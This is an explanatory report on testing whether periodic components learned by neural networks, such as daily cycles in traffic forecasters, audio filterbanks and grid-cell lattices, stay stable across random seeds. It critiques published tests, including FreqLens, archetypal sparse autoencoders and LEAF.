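# Seed-Stability Tests for Learned Periodic Components in Neural Networks

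## Learned periods, random seeds and the question the test asks

A seed-stability test checks whether something a neural network has learned depends on the random choices made during training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers train the same network several times, each with a different random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices), and check whether it learns the same thing each time. This report covers periodic components, which are parts of a trained network that oscillate at one frequency, such as a 24-hour cycle in a model that forecasts road traffic. If that cycle appears under every seed, the random start probably did not produce it. This does not show that the data produced it, because the runs share more than the data.

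### Periods in a series, and what a short window can show

Take hourly counts of cars on a road, with an average of 400 and a smooth daily swing between 150 and 650. A cosine describes them:

$$x_t = 400 + 250\cos(2\pi f t + \varphi)$$

The period is the time one repetition takes, 24 hours. The frequency $f$ is its inverse, 1/24, or about 0.042 repetitions per hour. The amplitude, 250, is the height of the peak above the average, and the phase $\varphi$ sets the hour when the peak occurs.

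Real traffic has a morning peak and an evening peak, so a single cosine fits it badly. Adding a second cosine with a period of 12 hours helps a lot. Any pattern that repeats exactly every 24 hours is a sum of cosines with periods of 24, 12, 8, 6 hours and so on. A 12-hour component in a traffic model may therefore just be part of the shape of the daily pattern, and need not correspond to anything that happens every 12 hours.

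Splitting a signal into such waves is the business of Fourier analysis, and the version for digitised signals, as Analog Devices' *The Discrete Fourier Transform* explains, is the discrete Fourier transform. For each of a fixed list of frequencies, it multiplies the series by a wave of that frequency and adds up the products. Where the series contains the wave, the products reinforce one another; where it does not, they mostly cancel. For a window of $L$ values:

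$$X_k = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} x_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/L}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, L-1$$

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine in one term. The size of $X_k$ gives the strength of the wave with frequency $k/L$, and the angle of $X_k$ gives the wave's phase.

The shortest measurable period is two time steps, because an oscillation needs at least one high reading and one low one. This corresponds to a frequency of 0.5, known as the Nyquist frequency. Taboga (2021), in *Discrete Fourier Transform*, gives the matching theorem that samples determine a continuous signal perfectly only if all its frequencies lie below half the sampling rate. A faster oscillation produces the same samples as a slower one, so a cycle of 50 minutes, read once an hour, yields the same numbers as a cycle of 5 hours.

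The other limit is the frequency resolution, about $1/L$. Two waves whose frequencies differ by $1/L$ drift apart by one full repetition over the window. If they differ by much less, they stay nearly in step, and their sum looks like a single wave. With 96 hourly values, the transform's periods are 96, 48, 32, 24, 19.2, 16 hours and so on down to 2. This spacing is coarse around the daily cycle, whose neighbours are 32 and 19.2 hours. A weekly cycle of 168 hours is not on the list, since the window holds only 57 percent of one repetition. Further assumptions can allow more precision. For example, someone who knows beforehand that the window contains exactly one wave and little noise can estimate its frequency far more finely than $1/L$.

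### Where a network keeps a period

The simplest periodic component is a frequency stored as a trainable parameter. *DEPTS* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) builds a forecaster around a sum of cosines with trainable amplitudes and frequencies, and *FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with 32 learnable frequencies. In such models, each learned frequency $f$ directly gives a period of $1/f$.

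Some models, though, contain a cycle whose period they did not learn. In *CycleNet* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the user supplies the cycle length, 168 hours for traffic data, and training fits only the cycle's shape. The period will be the same for every seed because the user fixed it, so the agreement is not evidence that the model learned a stable period.

A period can also appear in ordinary weights, without a frequency parameter. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The paper applies a Fourier transform to the model's embedding matrix, the table of weights that turns each input number into a vector. Only 6 of the 56 distinct frequencies had a non-negligible size. Weights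 like these are sparse in the Fourier basis, meaning that a few waves describe them almost completely. The "time step" in this case is one integer, which doesn't change the mathematics.

Researchers find other periodic patterns after training, in a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few reusable pieces. The search found circles on which the days of the week lie in calendar order, so that one trip round the circle is a period of seven days.

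The difference matters for the test because a stored frequency exists whether or not anyone looks for it, while a sparse spectrum or a circle comes out of an analysis that somebody chose.

### What a seed changes

Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed recipe that starts from the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists where an ordinary network uses that sequence: in setting the starting weights, in shuffling the training examples before each pass through the data, and in dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. In PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, one command seeds the generator on every device, but researchers can also give each source of randomness its own seed and vary them one at a time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) did so over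 thousands of runs and found that varying only the starting weights gave almost the whole spread in test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.158 percent, compared with 0.160 percent when everything varied.

The seed does not control all the randomness in a training run. Low-level libraries for graphics processors often run in a slightly unpredictable way because it is faster. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points out that this behaviour cannot be seeded, only switched off, which reduces speed by roughly 15 percent for the library it tested. More important for periodic components, many things in a training run are not random to begin with. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, note that biases and normalisation weights, two common kinds of parameter, start at constant values. A new seed does not change these starting values,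 or those of any other parameter set by a fixed rule.

Training a neural network from different starting weights can produce different final weights. Training moves the weights in small downhill steps on the loss, which measures the model's error on the training examples. A neural network's loss is not convex, so these steps can stop in many separate places. If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, every start would lead to the same lowest value.

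One cosine is enough to show this. Suppose a program fits a cosine to a clean 96-hour window of the daily cycle. It always uses the best amplitude and phase, and it adjusts only the frequency by downhill steps. The share of the variation that a cosine of frequency $f$ explains is roughly

$$R(f) \approx \left(\frac{\sin\big(\pi L (f-f_0)\big)}{\pi L (f-f_0)}\right)^2, \qquad f_0 = \tfrac{1}{24},\; L = 96$$

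This equals 1 at the right answer, falls to zero at a distance of $1/L$, and then rises and falls in ever lower ripples. A fit that starts between 19.2 and 32 hours reaches 24. A fit that starts between 16 and 19.2 hours moves to the top of the nearest ripple and stops near 17.7 hours, where the cosine explains around 5 percent of the variation. Real training is messier, since it uses many windows, noisy steps and many components at once, but even in this toy case the final frequency can depend on the initial one.

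Full-sized networks are even more sensitive. Kwok and colleagues copied a network early in training, altered as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both networks on identical data in identical order. The two reliably ended up in different basins of the loss, meaning that the loss rose and then fell along the straight line between their final weights. The same change made later in training had no such effect.

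Two networks can have different weights but behave the same way. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A seed-stability test therefore compares learned periods rather than raw weights. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two runs learned the same periods, because they can make equally good forecasts in different ways. Accuracy also varies between seeds. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran each of 186 experiments under 100 seeds and found nearly three times as many unusually bad runs among time-series forecasters as among image classifiers. They observe that most studies use only three to ten runs.

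### Why a period might return in every run

Researchers usually hope to explain a learned period by the data, and sometimes the evidence for this is good. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined how language models embed the numbers 0 to 999 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they tried, across quite different architectures. They found the same peaks in raw counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. In their addition experiments, networks that learned six-digit addition in base 10 encoded remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while networks that learned it in base 15 encoded remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Rerunning the base-10 experiment under more seeds could not have shown that the periods depend on the base.

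A shared starting point can produce the same agreement. Fan and colleagues set their model's starting frequencies with a discrete cosine transform of the data, a close relative of the Fourier transform. This gives every seed the same starting frequencies on the same data, so the runs agree before training begins. The periods still come from the data, but the transform found them, and training may have added nothing. A starting rule that ignores the data is worse for the test, because a dense enough grid of starting frequencies includes one close to that of any period. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, raises a similar problem because every run begins from the same pretrained weights. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable under small changes than freshly initialised ones. A circle that appears in all ten fine-tuning runs may therefore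 already have been in the pretrained model.

A model's own bounds and penalties can also make learned frequencies stable across seeds. Designers often confine a learnable frequency to a range, and they may add a penalty that pushes frequencies apart so that several do not collapse onto one value. Chen and colleagues do both. If training pushes a frequency to the edge of its range, it ends up at almost the same value under every seed, and that value reflects the limit. The penalty has a subtler effect, because it favours a particular spacing on any data, including data with no cycle.

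Finally, the analysis itself can introduce the regularity. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, read numbers out of language models with a probe, a small decoder fitted to the activations, which they built entirely out of sine waves. Its output would be sinusoidal whatever the models had learned, so the evidence for a sinusoidal representation is that this probe decoded numbers more accurately than probes of other shapes did. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, sorted 8,192 features from the last encoder layer of a time-series model into categories by how well each correlated with artificial test signals, and labelled 1,439 of them "seasonality". Different signals or a different threshold could change that count.

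To study the weekday circle as a continuous ring, researchers average the activations for each day and draw a smooth closed curve through the seven points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the stretches between the points in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model behaves as if it had seven separate states, with little of meaning in between. The days do lie in a circle, but the continuity came from the curve. A closed curve can be drawn through any seven points, so the ring would look continuous under any seed.

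Put schematically, the period that researchers report is the output of a long procedure:

$$\text{period} = F(\text{data},\ \text{starting rule},\ \text{bounds and penalties},\ \text{analysis},\ \text{seed})$$

A seed-stability test changes the last argument, the seed, and holds the other four fixed. If the output stays the same, the seed made little difference. But the test rules out only the causes that changing the seed affects. Any of the other four arguments, alone or in combination, could still explain the output, and telling them apart requires changing them too. Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous. If a period appears in only one run out of five, the random start may have produced it, or the data may contain it and the other four runs may have stopped at the wrong local minimum.

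Periods can match across random seeds without having been learned. In an extreme case, a model's frequencies start from a fixed rule and their learning rate, the size of the training steps, is zero. Every run then ends with exactly the same periods because training never changes them.

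## A published test: five runs of FreqLens

FreqLens differs from that extreme case because its frequencies are trained, at five times the learning rate of the other weights. Chen and colleagues trained the model under five seeds on hourly road-traffic data, and every run ended with one period close to 24 hours and another close to 12. They conclude that both periods are properties of the data. Their paper is a preprint. Its header names KDD '26, a large data-mining conference, but that isn't evidence that the conference accepted it. The header places the conference in Washington, DC, whereas a notice from MCML (2026), a Munich research centre, places it on Jeju Island in South Korea.

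### The model

FreqLens takes the last 96 time steps of a group of related series and forecasts the next 96 or 192. It makes two forecasts, one through a periodic path and one through a non-periodic path, and then combines them.

The periodic path uses 32 cosine waves. Each has a trainable phase and a trainable frequency, which makes 64 numbers in a model of about 465,000 parameters. The model does not store a frequency directly. It stores an unrestricted number $\theta$ and converts it:

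$$f = f_{\min} + (f_{\max} - f_{\min})\,\sigma(\theta), \qquad \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad f_{\min} = \frac{1}{10L},\; f_{\max} = 0.5,\; L = 96$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $f$ stays within its bounds for any value of $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the period is about 4 time steps, and at $\theta = -2.42$ it is 24. The upper bound on $f$ is the Nyquist frequency. The lower bound allows periods of up to 960 steps, ten times the input window, which is 40 days of hourly data or 160 hours of data recorded every ten minutes.

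Before training, Chen and colleagues space the 32 frequencies evenly in log frequency between 1/96 and 0.5, so each is the same multiple of the one before. Even spacing in ordinary frequency would have put about half of the waves at periods between 2 and 4 steps. The starting frequencies are not random, so they are the same for every seed.

A small scoring layer then selects 8 of the 32 waves. During training it uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores so that waves with slightly lower scores are sometimes selected. The seed therefore does affect this step. As training proceeds, the temperature setting falls from 1.0 to 0.1, which turns a soft weighting of the waves into a nearly yes-or-no choice.

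The periodic path adds up the contributions of the selected waves, so a user can see how much of a forecast came from the 24-hour wave, for example. Chen and colleagues prove that these contributions equal Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. This follows from the addition, because the Shapley value of each term in a plain sum is the term itself. The proof concerns how to credit the waves for a forecast, and it would also hold for a wave with a period of 17 hours.

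The other path, called the residual path, is an ordinary small network that forecasts from the window without waves. One learned number, $\alpha$, sets the weight of the periodic path. On the traffic data, $\alpha$ averaged 0.59 over the five runs, and Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the waves explain about 60 percent of the prediction.

Training minimises the forecast error plus three penalties:

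$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}}$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the forecast. The sparsity term penalizes the model for selecting many waves. The reconstruction term trains the waves to fit the input window in addition to the future, so a wave can lower the loss without improving the forecast. The diversity term keeps the frequencies apart with a penalty that grows steeply as neighbouring frequencies get closer on the log scale.

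### How the runs were trained and scored

Chen and colleagues used the seeds 42, 123, 456, 789 and 2024. Each run lasted at most 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and stopped early if the error on held-out data had not improved for 10 epochs. They set the learning rate to 0.001 for ordinary weights and to a higher 0.005 for the frequencies and phases so that the frequencies would converge sooner.

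Kong, Zheng and Sun (2025) made the opposite choice in an earlier test, reported in *Frequency-Constrained Learning for Long-Term Forecasting*. They argue that large steps carry a frequency past the slow cycles and leave it stuck at a fast one. They built an artificial series of 512 values from three slow waves, with frequencies of 0.015, 0.025 and 0.035, two weaker fast waves and some noise. They fitted five cosines to it under each of ten seeds, and counted a learned frequency as a hit if it lay within 0.005 of a slow one. The hit rate was 100 percent when the fit started from the strongest peaks of a Fourier transform and the frequencies had a learning rate of one millionth. When the frequencies started at random values, the results were scattered and leaned towards the fast waves.

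That perfect score is mostly due to the transform, because in 2,000 steps at such a low learning rate, a frequency can move by only about 0.002, less than half the tolerance. Still, this test had one advantage over a test on real data, because Kong and colleagues knew the right answers.

For real series, Chen and colleagues compared each run's learned periods with four familiar ones: 12 hours, 24 hours, a week (168 hours) and a month (720 hours). They counted a match when the relative difference was at most 15 percent, so any learned period from 20.4 to 27.6 hours matches the daily cycle. The paper does not apply this threshold uniformly. One figure marks matches within 20 percent, and the table of results for the traffic data includes two long periods that match only at this looser threshold.

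### What each run found

The paper reports forecasts for seven datasets and lists the periods learned with each seed for two of them, Traffic and Weather. Traffic contains hourly readings from road sensors, so a window of 96 steps covers four days. Weather contains meteorological readings taken every ten minutes, so 96 steps cover 16 hours. All periods below are in hours and come from models that forecast 96 steps ahead.

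| Seed | Traffic, daily | Traffic, half-daily | Traffic, slower | Weather, daily | Weather, half-daily | Weather, weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 24.5 | 11.9 | none | 25.3 | 10.9 | 160.0 |
| 123 | 24.7 | 11.8 | none | 24.8 | 10.9 | 160.0 |
| 456 | 24.6 | 11.8 | none | 22.2 | 11.7 | 160.0 |
| 789 | 24.6 | 11.7 | 582.6 | 21.4 | 11.9 | 160.0 |
| 2024 | 24.6 | 11.8 | 135.6 | 24.9 | 11.2 | 160.0 |

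On Traffic, the learned daily period averages 24.6 hours and the half-daily period 11.8 hours, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The five runs are closer to one another than to the true periods of 24 and 12 hours. Every daily value is above 24 and every half-daily value is below 12. The average daily value is off by 0.6 hours, six times the standard deviation between seeds.

The longer Traffic periods are much less consistent across runs. Seed 2024 produced a period of 135.6 hours, which Chen and colleagues list under the weekly cycle, and seed 789 produced one of 582.6 hours, which they list under the monthly cycle. Each is about 19 percent shorter than the cycle it is listed under. The other three runs have no entry for either cycle.

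The results on Weather are nearly the reverse of those on Traffic. The faster cycles vary more than they do on Traffic, with the daily period ranging from 21.4 to 25.3 hours (average 23.7) and the half-daily period from 10.9 to 11.9 hours (average 11.3). The slowest period is reported as 160.0 hours in every run. Chen and colleagues count it as the weekly cycle with an error of 4.8 percent, although it is also the longest period the model can represent on ten-minute data.

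Forecast accuracy varied more between seeds than the learned daily period did. On Traffic, the mean squared error averaged 0.268 with a standard deviation of 0.014, or about 5 percent of the average, while the daily period varied by about 0.4 percent. Runs that differed noticeably in accuracy had therefore learned almost the same daily period. FreqLens also had a lower mean squared error than the other forecasters in the comparison, the best of which, iTransformer, had an error of 0.442. iTransformer did better on mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, with 0.302 against 0.362 for FreqLens.

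Chen and colleagues also looked for the Traffic periods without training, by applying a Fourier transform and keeping its two strongest peaks. This gave a daily period of 24.1 hours, closer to 24 than any of the five runs, but neither peak was near 12 hours. They count the half-daily cycle in favour of learning, because training adjusts the frequencies to improve forecasts, while the transform ranks them only by their strength in the series. However, they kept only two peaks, and the third or fourth might have been the 12-hour cycle.

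### The conclusions Chen and colleagues draw

FreqLens has no built-in calendar periods, such as 24 or 12 hours, and could learn any period between 2 and 960 hours. On the Traffic dataset, five runs with different random initial weights and orders of training examples learned daily periods within 0.2 hours of one another, close to the 24-hour cycle expected in road traffic. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the frequencies are "robust data properties, not artifacts of random initialization", and they describe the result as "genuine knowledge discovery".

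The FreqLens paper also offers physical explanations for the periods. It attributes the daily Traffic cycle to the morning and evening rush hours, and the half-daily one to variation in flow within the day. On Weather, it connects the daily cycle with the sun's heating and the weekly one with "weekly weather patterns". It presents the weekly result as the most impressive because the period is ten times as long as the input window.

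Chen and colleagues say the model can learn a daily period from 16-hour windows because evidence builds up across batches, the groups of 32 windows used for each training step. Each window shows only part of a day, but training goes through many windows that begin at different times. On this account, their combined effect moves a frequency towards a longer period, though more slowly than towards a cycle that fits inside one window.

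The same account explains the gaps in the Traffic results. Slow cycles need longer training, so the three runs with no weekly or monthly entry had not converged. If so, the missing entries are weak evidence about whether traffic has a weekly cycle. Chen and colleagues suggest longer training, or a curriculum that introduces frequencies in stages, but they don't report results from longer runs, which would test the explanation.

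The FreqLens paper lists three limitations. FreqLens does worse on series that have no strong cycles or whose behaviour drifts over time. It finds slow cycles less consistently across seeds than daily ones. The length of the input window limits the periods it can observe directly, so it has to learn longer ones across batches, which is slower.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that fixing the frequencies at known periods (12, 24 and 168 hours for Traffic) instead of training them reduced the forecast error by 29 percent on Traffic and 11 percent on Weather. They explain that learned frequencies are a compromise between forecasting well, staying apart from one another and describing the input. They still recommend learning the frequencies, because it requires no prior knowledge and could reveal a cycle that no expert expected.

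The method fails on Electricity, another of the seven datasets, with a mean squared error of 0.761 against 0.163 for iTransformer, even though $\alpha$ is 0.98 and the forecast comes almost entirely from the periodic path. Chen and colleagues attribute this to "spurious frequency lock-in", meaning that the frequencies settled on periods that do not fit the data. $\alpha$ varied little across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.007, so all of them relied on the periodic path, and all of them forecast badly. The paper does not list the periods by seed for this dataset, so readers cannot tell whether the five runs settled on the same wrong periods or on different ones.

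## Deciding what must differ between runs

Anyone planning a seed-stability test has to decide first what will differ between runs. Chen and colleagues' five runs of FreqLens differed in the starting values of the ordinary weights, the order of the training examples and the noise in the selection step. All five used the same 32 starting frequencies, which follow a fixed rule. The runs can therefore show whether the learned periods depend on the ordinary weights or the order of the data, but not whether they depend on the starting frequencies.

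### What to vary

| What differs between runs | If the period returns, it probably does not depend on | What could still produce the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training examples | the particular sequence of training steps | a shared starting point, the data or the design |
| Starting values of the other weights | how the rest of the network began | the component's own starting value, the data or the design |
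| Starting value of the component itself | where the component began | the data, or bounds and penalties that pull every start to the same place |
| Data sample | accidents of one sample | a cycle present in every sample, or the design |
| Model design | one particular bound, penalty, window length or training target | the data, or a feature that all the designs share |

A periodic component has its own starting value only if the model stores its frequency as a parameter. Nanda and colleagues found a Fourier pattern in the ordinary weights of their modular-addition network, so randomising those weights also gives the pattern a new start. FreqLens stores its frequencies separately from its other weights, so it is easy to randomise nearly half a million weights while leaving the 32 starting frequencies unchanged.

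Varying everything at once is a sensible first step. If the period still returns, a single set of runs has ruled out every varied factor as its cause. If it does not, varying one factor at a time will show which one the period depended on. Changing the data sample takes more care with time series than with images, because the sample has to keep whole stretches of time intact.

Researchers can make these choices by accident. In one study of sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few reusable pieces), the code seeded the global random generator once, before the loop over runs. Every run then saw the same batches in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found this by reading the code, as they report in *Ablating Archetypes*. They also compared three studies that all reported the "stability" of such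 autoencoders across seeds but tested different things. Two had varied the starting weights and fixed the batch order, while the third had varied the batch order and fixed the starting values of the part it measured.

Some studies repeat a measurement many times on one trained model, which does not test stability across seeds. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce the motion of a damped oscillator. They then scaled up the weights of one layer at a time by a small random amount and recorded which layer had the largest effect on each physical quantity. The same layer had the largest effect on velocity in 17 of 21 repetitions, which is evidence that the result does not depend much on the random perturbation. A second training run might give that role to a different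 layer, and repeating the measurement on the first model would not reveal this. Patkhedkar and colleagues label the repetitions as coming from one trained model and leave independently trained models to future work.

Perturbing a model early in training can affect what it goes on to learn. Kwok and colleagues did this when they altered a weight in a copied network and then finished training it.

### Stability and stabilisation

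"Stable across seeds" can describe two different results. Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" when separately trained models agree at the end of training, and "stabilisation" when runs that began at different points came closer together during training. Starting every run at the same point is an easy way to get stability without stabilisation.

Their example is the archetypal sparse autoencoder, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025. The reusable pieces in a sparse autoencoder are directions called atoms, and the full list of them is its dictionary. Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn noticeably different dictionaries under different seeds. The archetypal version was meant to fix this by making every atom a weighted average of fixed reference points:

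$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, with one atom per row, and the rows of $C$ are the reference points, which are cluster centres that the k-means algorithm finds in the activations before training. The weights $W$ start as the identity matrix, so $D = C$ at step zero. Fel and colleagues used the same $C$ for every seed. A new seed still changed the batch order and the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that decides which atoms to use. But they compared runs by their dictionaries, which were identical before training began.

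To see what the constraint itself contributed, Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between two runs every 100 steps instead of only at the end. For each atom in one dictionary, they found the closest atom in the other, calculated the cosine distance between them (0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle), and averaged these distances. They trained the autoencoders on 50 million tokens' worth of activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model.

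With the shared start, the distance between runs stayed at zero throughout. With random starts, archetypal autoencoders began about 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart, while ordinary autoencoders ended about 0.17 apart. Both kinds stabilised to some extent, but the ordinary kind stabilised more, even though the archetypal constraint was meant to cure the instability of ordinary autoencoders.

In a second experiment, Brzozowski and Chung tested the shared start directly by giving an ordinary autoencoder the cluster centres as its starting dictionary, without the archetypal constraint. They scored these runs by a stricter rule that pairs each atom with exactly one partner, so the figures are not comparable with those above.

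| Autoencoder | Distance between runs, image model | Distance between runs, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start was enough to produce the agreement, and adding the constraint made the runs agree less. The constraint also made the autoencoders worse at reconstructing activations. On the language model, the constrained autoencoders captured 76 percent of the variation, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary version with a random start.

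The evidence on archetypal autoencoders comes only from one layer of one language model and from pictures of rabbits, at settings taken from Fel and colleagues' own example, so the constraint might help elsewhere. The criticism of the original comparison applies either way. The runs in that comparison never differed, so their similarity does not show that the constraint made them converge.

Brzozowski and Chung also found a fault in how the original code measured distance. Activations often have a large mean, which makes the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction. In the language model, subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine similarity between centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Without this correction, dictionaries that stay near the data's mean look alike whatever they contain.

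The diagnostic is easy to apply to learned frequencies. A researcher saves the periods at regular intervals during training and plots one line per run. If the lines start apart, they show that the runs have stabilised if they come together, and that the starting values decided the result if they stay apart. If the lines start together and stay together, the plot can't show whether the starting values matter, however closely the runs agree.

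Brzozowski and Chung take convergence from different starts as evidence that the data constrain what the model learns. This inference is slightly hasty for periodic components, because a strong penalty on the spacing of frequencies could also make runs from random starts converge. Convergence rules out the starting values as the cause, but ruling out the penalty requires varying it too.

### Audio filters that stayed where they began

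Some years before FreqLens, audio researchers ran into the problem of trainable frequencies that hardly move. Many sound-recognition networks begin with a filterbank, a set of filters that each let through one band of frequencies. Designers traditionally spaced the bands along the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception. LEAF, a "learnable front end" for audio, made each band's centre frequency and width trainable so that the network could find a better layout for its task. Several groups noticed that the trained filters looked much like the initial mel filters.

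That observation has two possible explanations. The mel scale might already be the best layout, so training had nothing to improve. Or training might be unable to move the filters far from any starting layout. If every run starts from the mel scale, the results can't show which explanation is correct.

In *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) started a set of 40 filters from each of four layouts: the mel scale, the similar bark scale, an even spacing in hertz, and a deliberately poor random layout. They trained each set on two tasks, detecting speech in noisy recordings and identifying 397 species of bird. The tasks need different frequencies because most speech energy lies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, while birds sing at roughly 800 to 8,000 hertz.

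They measured how far each filter moved with the Jensen-Shannon distance. It treats a filter's response before training, $P$, and after training, $Q$, as two probability distributions and compares each with their average $M$:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for an unchanged filter to 1 for one that no longer overlaps with its starting band. The averages over the 40 filters were:

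| Starting layout | Speech detection | Bird identification |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Bark scale | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mel scale | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 |

A small shift in a narrow filter can produce a high distance, so the large figures for birds do not necessarily mean that the filters moved far. When Anderson and colleagues plotted the filters before and after training, the overall layouts had hardly changed, except for the random layout on the bird task, which moved towards even spacing. Four different layouts cannot all be the best, so the lack of movement is poor evidence that any of them was.

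Anderson and colleagues blame the optimisation. They argue that if it had worked properly, every starting layout would have reached similar performance. But on speech, the random layout finished with an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.807, against 0.862 for even spacing. On birds, the accuracies were much closer, from 71.5 to 73.4 percent. The layout may matter little there, because the rest of the network can adapt to almost any set of bands. Either way, the final frequencies reflect the starting layout more than birdsong. One weakness of the study is that it reused a single random layout throughout, so it covers four starting points and not a random sample of them.

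How far filters move also depends on the training objective. A year earlier, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, had compared training on labelled sounds with a method that uses no labels and teaches the network to recognise when two clips come from the same recording. With labels, the filters stayed close to their starting scale. (The paper's introduction suggests instead that they converged to similar layouts regardless of where they started.) Without labels, LEAF's filters moved much further, and those that started at random ended up on an almost linear scale.

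Later studies have mostly confirmed that LEAF's filters barely move during training. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) compared trained and untrained filters on three tasks, found almost no change, and suggested that the initial filters may be optimal. It used only one starting layout, so its comparison can't support that suggestion over the alternative. *Adaptive Representations of Sound for Automatic Insect Recognition* (2023) is a partial counterexample. The filters' overall coverage of the spectrum hardly changed there either, but individual filters shifted and changed places, and training them improved insect recognition.

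Some newer designs no longer train the centre frequencies. In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) adjust only how sharply each filter is tuned as the sound changes. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) fixes the filterbank in all four versions it compares and trains only the next stage, which evens out loudness.

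### Grid cells, where the design sets the period

Changing only the random starting values leaves the model's design the same in every run. A long dispute in neuroscience about grid cells shows how much this can matter. Grid cells are neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. These locations form a triangular lattice, and its period is the distance between neighbouring locations. Several groups trained recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one step to the next) on path integration, the task of tracking one's position from one's own velocity, and found units with similar lattices. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, conclude that networks trained on this task develop hexagonal grid cells if their units cannot have negative activity.

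Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration while varying the architecture, optimiser, seed and other settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like a grid cell, even under a lenient test that required only a single unit to pass.

Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when the target was a set of bumps of activity centred on different places, each surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity in a particular form called a difference of softmaxes. They did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or simple bumps without the ring. Wider bumps produced grids with longer periods, but at any one width, the periods from three runs clustered around a single value. A seed test at that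 width would have found a stable period, and a researcher who never changed the width could easily have attributed it to the task.

Seeds mattered more with a closely related target, a difference of Gaussians. Schaeffer and colleagues searched the settings where Sorscher and colleagues' theory allows grids to form. One of the 1,086 runs scored better than the successful target, but two runs with the same settings and different seeds scored poorly.

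Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agree with their theory, since grids emerge robustly where it predicts them and do not emerge where it predicts their absence. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the training targets and has little to do with path integration. They also disputed the claim of robustness, saying that the reply had varied the bump width only between 11 and 13 centimetres, whereas their own sweep covered 8 to 20. When they repeated the sweep with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, the grids were again highly sensitive to the width.

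The two groups also disagreed about new code from Sorscher and colleagues, in which simple bumps did produce lattices, though square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices disappeared when they reduced dropout or changed the learning rate or optimiser, while the networks still tracked position well.

Both sides accept that grids depend on the target, but they disagree about whether it is fair to say that path integration produces them. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 review, takes a more favourable view than Schaeffer and colleagues. It describes it as well established that networks learn grid cells robustly when they must track and encode position under biological constraints, chiefly non-negative and low activity. But it says the exact set of necessary constraints is unclear, particularly for standard recurrent networks.

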